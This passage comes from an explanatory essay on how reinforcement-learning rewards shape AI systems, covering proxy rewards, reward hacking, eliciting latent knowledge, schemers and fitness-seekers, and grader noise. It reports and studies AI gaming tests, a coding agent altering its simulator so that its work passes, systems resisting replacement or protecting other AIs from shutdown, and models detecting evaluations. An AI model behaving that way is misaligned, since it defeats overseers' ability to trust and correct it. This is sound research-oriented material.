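$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(\text{new evidence} - Q)$$

The term in brackets is a prediction error. A learner that expected 0 from a lion and got −10 lowers its estimate for lions, while one that already expected −10 leaves its estimate unchanged. The update doesn't train either learner to stop noticing lions, because noticing them improves its predictions.

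*Is RL involved in sensory processing* applies similar reasoning to an experiment that seems to show that reward plays a role in vision. Rats learned that a certain number of licks would bring a drop of water, and their primary visual cortex became active just when they expected the water. According to the essay, this happens because the rats' attention shifts at that moment and the whole cortex learns to expect the effects of the shift, so the reward itself need not be training vision.

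Alexander accepts much of this but doubts that later consequences explain why perception stays accurate. He imagines an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. Seeing a green arrow feels good, seeing a red one feels bad, and mistaking the colour has no later consequences. Yet nobody starts seeing red arrows as green. He suggests that reward may only be able to change the broad principles of vision, so that misreading one arrow would ruin everything else the investor sees.

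How reassuring this is depends on how the learner is built. A language model trained with RLHF or RLVR has no equivalent of a protected visual cortex. The score adjusts the same network that holds what the model knows, and "that is a lion" is itself an output that the grader scores. If the grader marks down bad news, the model becomes less likely to report it. The model did learn from prediction error earlier, when it was trained to predict text, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves some of that learning. Adding a component that predicts reward doesn't solve the problem, because that component learns to predict the grader's score for "that is a lion", not whether a lion is there.

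### The honest translator and the simulated judge

Even a system that understands the world very well has to be trained to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty of this training with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's many locks and sensors. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video they like.

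Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or let a thief put a picture in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So the designers add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

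At least two reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers are identical in the simple cases, but when the thief has fooled the camera, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong. The translator matches 990 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favors the simulator. If people make no mistakes, the two reporters tie. Christiano and colleagues describe training on labels, but a reward of 1 for each matching answer would give the same result. The conclusion of the four-step argument therefore looks slightly too generous, since a learner may learn its grader's verdict instead of the truth even when the grader is always right.

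Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would find the translator, since the predictor already has the knowledge and translating it might be the most natural way to answer. They do not argue that the simulator is likelier, but they want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way of failing.

The obvious fixes also have problems. For example, designers could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a person who sees only a normal-looking video gives the same answer whatever happened off camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this fix. It uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers vary a lot without being more honest. Where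 simulating a person is much easier than translating, this trick is also easier than translating.

### When a better score can mean a worse result

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

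$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2.

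| Policy | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Roll a die, clean everything on a six | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

A proxy that rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom is safer, because it isn't hackable as long as the robot does the same thing every day. But if the robot may act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Compared with cleaning the kitchen every day, cleaning the whole house on one day in six raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.33 and halves the true reward.

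Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every randomised policy is available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is easiest to follow for a robot that can pick a plan at random at the start and stick to it. The robot can mix the plan that is best on both rewards (clean everything) with the one that is worst on both (clean nothing) in any proportion. Any other policy scores the same as one of these mixtures on the proxy, and the same as a possibly different one on the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen, for example, matches a 0% chance of cleaning everything on the proxy and a 33% chance on the true reward. Any mixture in between, such as a one in six chance, then beats the kitchen policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. This is avoided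 only if the two proportions are equal for every policy, in which case the rankings are identical.

Language models sample their outputs at random, so the theorem seems to imply that almost every reward in use is hackable. This means only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, not that training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

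Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition closer to practice, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward for the behaviour of some starting policy. Hacking then means that the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy did, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. Suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room on a random half of the days, for an average true reward of 1.5. Cleaning the attic correlates with that reward at about 0.58. If training makes the robot clean only the attic, every day, the true reward falls to 1, which counts as hacking. If the robot had started by cleaning each room one day in five, for an average of 0.6, the same training would have been an improvement. Whether training on a flawed grader helps or harms can therefore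 depend on how good the starting policy was.

### Means mistaken for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a small world in which an almost correct proxy is disastrous. They study the common mistake of treating a means as an end. For example, Alice dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. Her AI assistant concludes that she likes vegetables and keeps cooking them, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

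Their world has three states, which we can illustrate with another of their examples, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the first state, the therapist waits for a patient and gets a reward of 0. At each step, a patient arrives with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the second, the patient practises resisting a compulsion for a minute, which is unpleasant and gives a reward of −1. The therapist can repeat this exercise or move on to the third state, a cure, which gives a large reward $M$. After a cure, the therapist goes back to waiting.

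Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. A therapist that always moves on earns an average true reward of

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon} = \frac{0.99}{1.02} \approx 0.97$$

per step. One that repeats the exercise forever earns −1, the worst possible average. Now change the reward in one place only, and give the exercise 5 instead of −1, a twentieth of what a cure is worth.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
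|---|---|---|
| Always move on to the cure | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Repeat the exercise forever | −1 | 5 |

Maximising the proxy now produces the worst possible policy. A cure brings a large reward, but a long wait without reward follows it, while the exercise brings a reward at every step. The switch to this policy happens once the proxy's reward for the exercise exceeds about 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for a cure.

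Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of *value*, the future reward that a state leads to. They consider proxies that, up to shifting and rescaling, have the form

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ the value and $\beta$ the degree to which the proxy confuses the two. For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, maximising the proxy leads to the worst policy once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With the figures above, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough.

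Rewards learned from people can easily be far more muddled than that. People choose partly by what they expect to happen next, but a common method of reward learning assumes they choose by the reward of what they have just seen. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, the reward learned from unlimited data equals the value, apart from a constant. In the therapist's world, the learned reward would be 0 for waiting, 97.06 for the exercise and 99.03 for the cure. Comparisons of longer sequences produce a blend of reward and value.

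They also cite a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent received learned reward for getting close to the key, and it stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely.

Whether an error counts as "slight" depends on how much reward the policy can earn. If a proxy is never off by more than $e$ in any state, the policy that maximises it loses at most $2e$ per step compared with the best policy, because the proxy can overrate the chosen policy by at most $e$ and underrate the best one by at most $e$. Raising the reward for the exercise from −1 to 0.99 is an error of about 2, which is small next to a cure worth 100 but twice the best average the therapist can achieve. A grader is therefore fairly safe if, everywhere the policy can go, its errors are small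 compared with what the policy can actually earn.

The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real goal brings a large reward but occurs rarely, and a step towards it is easy to repeat. They concede that their exact definition of confusion is probably too restrictive for real settings. A rater makes a related mistake by rewarding a chatbot for references and a careful tone because accurate answers usually have them. Whether accuracy suffers depends on whether references are easier for the model to produce than correct answers.

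### Training to please

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and now directs the research organisation LawZero, applies the proxy view to today's systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that reinforcement learning trains models to please people, or more generally to respond in ways that get positive feedback, and that this gives them implicit goals nobody chose. He expects this to lead to reward hacking and to *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. He says companies keep trying to patch such behaviour but are not succeeding, partly because the most advanced models can now tell when someone is testing them.

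Bengio blames imitation as well as reward. He thinks that learning to imitate human text gives models human drives such as self-preservation, and he cites experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as reward hacking, since it is unclear what the system gains. He also points out that an ordinary language model can be asked only how a person would respond. This is very close to how the human simulator answers, so that problem comes from prediction as much as from reward.

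He concedes that neither he nor anyone else can guarantee that current methods will fail. He argues from the stakes, because he considers even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong unacceptable. He is working on a predictor trained to be honest instead of agreeable. "Pleasing" describes RLHF better than RLVR. A model rewarded for writing code that passes tests may exploit gaps in the tests, but its reward doesn't depend on anyone liking the code.

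### How much a safe reward would have to specify

The therapist's error was easy to find and correct. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, argues that with a capable enough agent, designers could not rule out all such errors in advance. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer can forbid both tricks after thinking of them, but there are far too many others to list.

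They measure the difficulty in bits of information. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy. To keep performance above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the expected true reward from maximising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, plus a margin. $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $p$ is the best chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome chosen beforehand.

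With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $v = 0.001$, the KL term is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, and if it is one in a billion, 4 billion. A person who picks the better of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so at least as many comparisons are needed. The factor $1/p$ arises because most of the acceptable outcomes a designer could describe will turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a list long enough to include one that is possible.

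A robot trained to maximise an arbitrary reward becomes catastrophic only if it is competent enough. A humanoid robot with an untrained network just falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent one would rearrange the world to get its reward. The safety threshold lies between these two levels of performance.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never revises it. The agent then knows its environment and finds the policy that exactly maximises the proxy. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. Each outcome's true reward is also independent of every other outcome's, so learning that one blackout is terrible gives no information about how bad a blackout a minute later would be.

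The independence assumption is the hardest to accept, because a reward model is meant to generalise from the outcomes people have judged to similar ones. The researchers partly address this with a version in which outcomes fall into groups that share a reward. They argue that the requirement stays enormous if reaching a group is about as hard as reaching any one outcome in it. But the groups are still independent of one another, and the argument is much weaker if a modest number of general principles, such as "do not disable safety equipment", determine most of what people care about.

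Relaxing the other assumptions helps too. The researchers prove that, under a mild condition, limiting how hard the agent optimises can make even a proxy with very little information useful. The limit is a penalty for drifting from a harmless starting policy, much like the one in RLHF. They also suggest updating the proxy as people see what the agent does, an approach that the theorem does not cover and that is close to Silver and Sutton's proposal. Today's systems typically train for a limited time and then run with fixed parameters, so they are not explicitly maximising anything when people use them. The researchers leave open whether such systems would behave as if they were.

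## The view that reward shapes a system without becoming its aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner claims that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce *reward optimisers*. Turner defines these as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

The disagreement starts with what a reward is. Many researchers see it as a measure of how good an outcome is, and think a successful learner adopts it as its goal. Turner sees it as a number that the training code uses to change a network, which leaves open what the changed network will pursue.

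### What a reward strengthens

Turner's main example is going out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, perhaps that the pizza shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun. You are then more likely to have those thoughts in similar situations. None of them is about reward. If you had been thinking about how good the pizza would feel, that thought would grow stronger too, and after enough meals you might eat mainly for the feeling. Turner accepts that people and machines can become reward optimisers this way, but the thought of reward has to occur before reward can strengthen it.

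Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At first, each press strengthens the computations the robot's network uses to recognise rubbish and move an arm. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could then seize the button and press it, which would make it more likely to do so again. Turner asks why it would want to. The robot was trained to put rubbish in a bin, and nothing in that training made pressing the button attractive for its own sake. The robot also has a reason to leave the button alone, since a future version of itself devoted to pressing buttons would let the rubbish pile up.

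Turner argues that a learner need not end up pressing the button, even though the convergence theorems seem to imply that it must, because they say it will find the policy with the most reward. In Turner's example, a drug on the other side of the world would be more rewarding than anything in your life. An algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would eventually send you there to take it, but real people can hear about the drug, predict what it would do to them and never try it. The theorem for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state forever, and a robot that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself.

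This works well for robots and people, for whom some experiments are fatal. It is less convincing for a language model practising on mathematics or code, where a bad attempt does almost no harm. In the sail experiment, the model failed to learn only one rewarded answer, which it could not have guessed. So gaps in exploration keep a language model from learning some rewarded behaviour, but only behaviour it would hardly ever produce by chance.

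Turner also rejects the common inference from "training selects for high reward" to "training produces something that wants reward". Evolution selected for genes that spread, yet people mostly want other things, like food, friends and status. Turner needs this example only to show that the inference can fail. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the SmartVault example, considers the evolution example a much stronger argument than the observation that people don't simply chase the reward signals in their own brains. Christiano thinks that observation is weak evidence because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward.

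### Biscuits and breeding

In policy-gradient training, the network isn't given the reward. Separate code uses the reward to adjust the network, which then starts its next attempt with no memory of the last one. People often compare reinforcement learning to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, which works because the dog likes biscuits. Selective breeding is a closer comparison. If you asked a hundred dogs to sit and bred only from those that did, after enough generations you would have dogs that sit on command without ever having had a biscuit.

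The comparison helps separate two easily confused worries about deception. The first is that if a grader sometimes accepts false answers, training makes those answers more common, whether or not the model has any goal. We can explain why the answer 12.8 became dominant in the sail experiment without supposing that the model wanted a reward. The second is that training might produce a system that does have a goal, such as scoring well, and deceives people to achieve it. This requires the model to acquire a goal, a step that the usual story about a model that "lies to get more reward" leaves out.

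The breeding analogy can also mislead. A biscuit never reaches a dog's brain either. The dog tastes it, and nerve signals then rewire the brain in a way that is not so different from an update to a network. Training also moves from the current network in small steps, rather than picking the best of all possible networks as the breeding analogy suggests, so it can miss an excellent policy if every policy near it does badly. And some systems do use predicted reward while they act. A game-playing program may search through possible moves and choose those that a second network, trained on past rewards, rates most highly. Turner therefore limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use such a model of the world.

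One reply is that all of this is true, but researchers themselves still aim for high reward. They compare training methods partly by how much reward the resulting policies earn, and keep the methods that do best. They also work on better exploration, so a new model may find a rewarded trick that an earlier one missed because it never tried it. The people who build these systems therefore keep pushing them towards behaviour that earns reward, even if no trained system ever pursues it.

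### Models that can work out the grading

Christiano's main objection is that training should favour seeking reward once a system understands the world well. A policy of choosing whatever will lead to reward then does better than a policy of trying to complete the task, because it also collects reward in cases where the grader rewards something other than completing the task. Christiano argues that limited exploration can preserve the task-focused policy only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, which is a demanding condition.

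Steve Byrnes, who studies reinforcement learning in brains and machines, replied that a learner's first few examples may fit both aims, so it could come to care about the task, about reward or about both, and it is hard to predict which. A learner that cared about the task and was clever enough might then avoid experiences that would change what it cared about. Lukas Finnveden thought this could happen if reward and task diverged only in rare and dramatic cases, such as seizing the button. It is less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. When people rate a chatbot's answers, the chatbot can nearly always get slightly higher ratings by thinking about what the raters will like.

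Finnveden's point is probably the most important in the exchange, since small, frequent differences are normal for graders of language models. Byrnes answered that other pressures in training can outweigh a slightly higher reward. That is possible, but the outcome then depends on the size of the grader's errors and the details of the algorithm. This is a much weaker position than saying that systems have no reason to care about reward.

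Turner had anticipated part of the objection, that a robot might think "putting rubbish away will lead to reward" early in training and have that thought strengthened. Turner replied that a robot working in a blue room would have no more reason to think about reward than about keeping the walls blue. This is a good answer for a network that starts with random parameters. But a language model has been trained on text about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original answer had missed this, and that RLHF may well strengthen thoughts about reward.

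Such thoughts do occur in the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described how that reasoning changed during a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. They looked for *metagaming*, their word for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had never trained on tests of that kind. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on hard engineering tasks. In one case the model wrote that it had to decide what to answer "to maximize final reward". Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, since on one test the length stayed about the same while metagaming rose steadily.

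*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that a model came to rely more on hints about reward than on direct instructions over this kind of training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since worked on measuring this tendency directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

This is strong evidence against the premise that trained systems rarely think about reward. It is weaker evidence that reward has become their aim, because a system may think about what is rewarded and still care about something else. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found very little successful reward hacking in the training tasks over the same period. On a test in which the model could falsify a survey about its own wish for power, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of bad behaviour ended close to where it began.

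### Which patterns of thought spread

Turner and Christiano agree that training strengthens some patterns of thought at the expense of others. The *behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is an attempt to identify which ones. It describes a system in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the system that affect its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. How common a pattern becomes also depends on how likely it was to be there in the first place, much as a conclusion in Bayesian reasoning depends on the prior as well as the evidence.

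A simple coding agent shows how this works. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. The causes and effects run in a chain:

1. The agent writes a program.
2. The program passes some tests and gets a score from the reward model.
3. These two results determine the reward.
4. The reward determines which patterns still have influence when people use the finished agent.
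5. The finished agent changes things in the world, for example by making someone money.

A motive can aim at any step in the chain. If it aims at step 2 or step 3, a competent agent brings about its own selection directly. If it aims at step 5, the agent has to get selected first, so it also tries to do well in training. A motive can also spread without aiming at reward or anything else in the chain, as long as reward rises with success at its aim. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. Editing the file wouldn't help the motive survive, because training doesn't use the file. But if the agent can't edit the file, the best way to raise the number is to pass the tests, so the motive spreads along with motives that aim at passing tests.

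The motive the developers wanted may earn less reward than other motives. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and one of them mistakenly expects 12.8 when the correct answer is 12.7. An agent that wants to write a correct program will pass nine, while one that wants to pass tests, for whatever reason, will add a special case for the faulty test and pass all ten. The table compares some idealised agents, including what each would do if developers credibly offered it a high reward for behaviour that would lead them to replace it.

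| What the agent pursues | Tests passed | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program | 9 | Declines |
| High reward on this task | 10 | Accepts |
| Influence on the finished agent | 10 | Declines, to avoid replacement |
| A long-term goal that requires such influence | 10 | Declines, to avoid replacement |
| A patchwork of habits that happen to pass tests | 10 | Depends on the habits |

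Researchers call an agent of the fourth kind a *schemer*. Agents that pursue reward or influence for its own sake are *fitness-seekers*, meaning systems whose final aim is their own selection or a close cause of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find the whole class plausible. Reward is a simple goal that works in every training task, and a system that pursues it doesn't need to reason about what the reward is for. The same is true of other goals close to selection.

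One of these concerns single actions. Reinforcement learning often credits an action at time $t$ with its *return*, the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Language models usually get one reward at the end of a task. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), every action then has the same return, so an agent that cares only about the return on its current action behaves exactly like one that cares about reward on the whole task. The two could behave differently in other settings. Redwood Research suggests that the agent with the narrower aim may be less dangerous, because a takeover would need many actions and that agent cares only about the return on its current one.

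An agent that seeks influence is more worrying than one that seeks reward. Developers may be able to catch a reward-seeker by making it the offer in the table, if it believes them. But if they respond by training until no agent accepts, the remaining agents may decline for the wrong reason, because testing and retraining also select for whatever passes the tests.

The model leaves so many motives open that we can't tell from rewards alone which one to expect, so we have to weigh other considerations. A single aim may need less machinery than a collection of habits, but habits are quicker to act on. A schemer could have any of a great many long-term goals, while there are only a few kinds of fitness-seeking. A schemer in training may also do nothing but seek reward for years, so that its original goal weakens from lack of use. Nobody knows how much weight each consideration deserves. Current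 models also stay well short of the highest possible reward, partly because they never try many of the tricks that would earn it, and so they keep much of the character they had before.

### Why the starting point matters

Geodesic, a research organisation in Cambridge, England, published some toy models of this in 2026. The simplest has three behaviours. Two earn the same reward and the third earns less. Under the policy-gradient rule for a learner with one logit per action, the gap between the two equally good behaviours changes at the rate

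$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\log\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(2)} \;=\; (r-\bar r)\,\bigl(\pi(1)-\pi(2)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the reward they share and $\bar r$ the current average. The first factor is positive as long as the learner sometimes does the worse thing. The second is positive if behaviour 1 is the commoner of the two. So the commoner behaviour pulls further ahead, though it is no better. The learner tries it more often, which gives training more chances to strengthen it.

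Suppose a grader is always right, and a model starts out getting 10% of its answers right. The model reaches 60% of those correct answers by working out the truth and 40% by working out what the grader expects. Both methods earn the same reward. If we apply the training rule in very small steps, the 60/40 split changes as the model improves.

| Answers the model gets right | Share reached by working out the truth |
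|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

If we swap the starting shares, the grader-predicting method grows to 97% instead. The success rates would be the same throughout, so nobody could tell the two runs apart from their scores. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that this growth happens whenever such a learner has several equally good options with unequal starting shares.

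The effect depends on how the learner stores its policy, and networks with billions of parameters don't keep one logit per method. Under the RLHF objective, for instance, the best policy multiplies the probabilities of both methods by the same factor, which leaves the split at 60 to 40. But here too, the split comes from the starting model, not the reward.

Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic simulated this starting from an even split between two behaviours, some runs ended up strongly favouring one and some the other, depending on what the learner happened to try first. Larger batches and smaller steps made the runs more alike.

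In another of Geodesic's models, an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time, while a hack always earns full reward. Suppose the system being trained starts by making honest attempts 10% of the time and hacking 0.1% of the time, and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.081. The honest logit rises by $0.1 \times 0.719 = 0.072$ times the step size and the hacking logit by $0.001 \times 0.919 = 0.0009$ times the step size, so honest work grows much faster even though it earns less reward on average. Once the system nearly always works honestly, though, the average reward is close to 0.8, and only the hack earns more than that. With enough further training, hacking becomes the dominant behavior. A starting point that favors honest work only delays this, but the delay may last longer than the training run.

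Barzdukas and colleagues showed a related effect in a real language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice science questions correctly if they are labelled A and refuses to answer if they are labelled B. "Bob" does the reverse. After this stage, the model spoke as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

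Correct rewards taught the model to play someone who tells the truth under one label and refuses under the other, though it hadn't forgotten any science. This shows that a perfectly accurate grader can improve a model's answers in training and ruin them elsewhere. The researchers built the two characters to get this result, so it isn't evidence of how often anything similar happens by itself.

They also ran a version with dates. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those, but it still did badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed the problem for that year but didn't change how the model did on the 2027 tasks. If a developer kept retraining such a model on recent work, it would always do badly on the following year's tasks.

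A model's starting tendencies come partly from the text it is trained on before it receives any reward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this text's effects on a model's alignment weaken in later training but survive it. Later stages matter too, because each starts from the model the previous stage produced. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models agents trained on several goals in turn this way. For example, an agent that is caught and penalised for a hack early on may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned reward. It is uncertain how much developers can achieve by giving a model good starting tendencies. Geodesic Research, which is now testing this on large models, believes that nobody has yet seriously measured how well such tendencies survive long reinforcement learning.

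On the shaping view, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever was already producing rewarded answers, which can include a habit of working things out honestly. It guarantees neither truth nor reward as the system's aim. Whether an honest habit survives a faulty grader depends partly on when the faults arrive. Suppose the grader marks 5% of questions wrongly, so that working out the truth earns an average reward of 0.95 and predicting the grader earns 1. In the toy model, if the two methods start equally likely, the logit of the grader-predicting method rises relative to the other's at a rate of 0.025. If a long period of accurate grading has first reduced that method to 1% of answers, the rate is about 0.001, or 25 times slower. A training run of ordinary length might then end with the honest method still producing most answers, while a much longer run with the same grader would not.

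## What happens when the grader is sometimes wrong

The toy model in the last section assumed that a policy could predict its grader's mistakes, but often no policy can. If a grader marks 5% of answers wrongly for reasons unrelated to their content, the mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn. Defenders of the grounded-reward view can accept such errors if they only slow learning. On the proxy view, training converges to the grader's standard, including its mistakes. Which view is right about a given grader depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause the mistakes.

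### Mistakes that strike by chance

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Their simplest case has one question and two kinds of answer, right and wrong. The model answers wrongly with probability $p$. The grader accepts right answers at a true-positive rate TPR and wrong ones at a false-positive rate FPR, and the difference between these rates is

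$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has $J=1$, and one that tosses a coin has $J=0$. If a grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, $J$ is negative. The effect on training follows in three steps:

1. A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides by the standard deviation of the reward, $\sigma$. The average advantages therefore differ by $J/\sigma$.
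2. The policy-gradient update weights each kind of answer by how often it comes up. The net effect is to change the logit of a wrong answer at the rate $-\eta\,p(1-p)\,J/\sigma$.
3. When a logit moves, the probability moves $p(1-p)$ times as much.

Together these give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model gets half its answers wrong. The average reward is then 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.49 and $J/\sigma$ is 1.22. With a perfect grader, $J/\sigma$ would be 2. The model therefore learns at about 61% of the speed it would with a perfect grader, but it still moves toward getting every answer right.

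Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems and randomly flipping some of the test suite's verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
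| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisier runs were still improving, so it is unknown whether they would have caught up with the error-free run.

The formula may explain why the two graders with $J=0.3$ had different results. At the start of training, the model got about 87% of its answers wrong. If we treat all the problems as equally hard, the grader that rejects 70% of right programs allows learning at 52% of the error-free speed, and the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs allows 23%. Once the model gets more than half its answers right, the second grader allows faster learning than the first. Gupta and Joshi note that practitioners have received conflicting advice, either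 to avoid false positives above all or simply to maximise $J$. By this formula, avoiding false positives matters most early in training and on hard problems.

Random grading errors do change the accuracy a model ends up with if training penalizes drifting from the starting model. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$, where $J$ is the rate at which the grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is right half the time and $\beta = 0.2$. Training with a perfect grader ($J=1$) ends at 99.3% accuracy, but with $J=0.3$ it ends at 81.8%, however long it runs. Rad and colleagues find a similar balance point for GRPO.

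The theory also assumes that the grader's mistakes are random and independent across attempts. But a wrong entry in an answer key penalises the same right answer every time. On the sail problem, the key wrongly listed 12.8, so the grader accepted none of the right answers and about 15% of the wrong ones. $J$ was therefore about −0.15, and the model learned the wrong answer.

*Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap* (Schonfeld and Wisnia, 2026) reports a similar contrast between people and neural networks. It analysed data from 292 people choosing between two options whose payoff rates, 75% and 25%, occasionally swapped. After a swap, everyone followed the latest feedback too closely for a while, but 99.3% settled on the better option, after ten trials on average. Ordinary networks trained on a fixed set of labels, 40% of them wrong, went on to memorise the wrong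 labels, much as the model in the sail experiment did. However, these networks weren't learning from reward.

### Answers the model never gives

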